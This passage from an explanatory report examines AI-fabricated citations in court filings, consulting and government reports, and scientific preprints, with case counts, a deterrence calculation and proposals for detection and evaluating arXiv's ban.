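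The European definition of research data that they quote in support may weaken their case, because it covers documents "other than scientific publications". This appears to exclude the articles a review cites, though perhaps not the numbers a reviewer extracts from them. The US definition they quote has no such exclusion.

Fiorillo takes a broader view and considers any fabricated reference academic misconduct, even if it was unintentional. That is an ethical judgement and does not meet the federal requirements for proof. The narrower argument could still apply to many papers, since Topaz and colleagues found that fabricated references were especially common in review articles.

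### Reports without a court or journal

Consulting firms and governments also publish documents that people rely on, often without outside review. According to Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of ...*, the consulting firm KPMG published a report about AI that contained many hallucinations. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, collected five cases, including one in South Africa, in which AI-generated text or citations embarrassed governments.

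In *Mata*, Avianca's lawyers had a strong reason to look up every case, and a judge could demand copies. A consulting report has no opposing side to check it. Its buyers may want to use its conclusions rather than test them, and outsiders may see it only after publication. If someone then finds fabricated citations, no judge automatically considers a fine, and no journal editor can retract the report. A client could partly make up for this by requiring the firm to verify every reference and pay for corrections.

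### Deterrence and detection

Court cases involving hallucinations seem to have become less frequent in 2026. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. Some of this decline may disappear as Charlotin adds older decisions. His database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, but it contained only 117 from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions came from earlier quarters.

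Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools, not penalties. Meanwhile, AI use has grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If the decline is real, AI-assisted filings have probably become less likely to contain a fake case.

But fewer fake cases would not necessarily mean fewer errors. The Fifth Circuit wrote in February that the problem now often appears as false quotations or false statements of law, according to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026). These are harder to find than a fake case because the cited decision can be real.

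Earlier years offer little sign that fines deter lawyers. By Vaquill's count, US cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by October 2026, even though *Mata* had become a landmark case. There might have been more without the fines, since many more lawyers were using AI. Even a direct warning does not always work. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who had cited a made-up case, promised not to do it again, and cited more non-existent cases at the end of the next sentence.

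For an author who cares only about avoiding punishment, checking is worthwhile if

**chance of an invented reference × chance of punishment × cost of punishment > cost of checking**

Suppose a reference list has a 10% chance of containing an invented work, and checking it takes two hours, which the author values at $100 in total. If a one-year ban would cost the author the equivalent of $20,000, checking is worth the time only if arXiv would punish at least one offence in 20. At one in 50, the expected loss from not checking is $40, less than the value of the time. Most authors have other reasons to check, such as their reputation, but the example shows why Richardson worries about selective enforcement. A harsher ban could make up for a low chance of punishment, but it would also do more damage when arXiv punished the wrong person.

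Detecting fabricated references before publication can keep them out of the literature even if it deters nobody from submitting them. An editor can return a reference list that contains invented works without having to prove recklessness or AI use. More checking also makes punishment more likely, so if a journal introduced both checks and penalties and then published fewer fabricated references, the fall would not show which measure had worked.

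The large audits of scientific papers cannot yet show whether arXiv's ban has had any effect. Zhao and colleagues' data end in August 2025 and Topaz and colleagues' in February 2026, both before the announcement. A useful test would compare submissions to arXiv before and after May 2026 with those to a preprint server without such a penalty. It would need to include submissions that moderators rejected. If the share with invented references fell among all submissions, authors had probably become more careful, but if it fell only among the papers that arXiv posted, moderators had probably become better at catching invented references.
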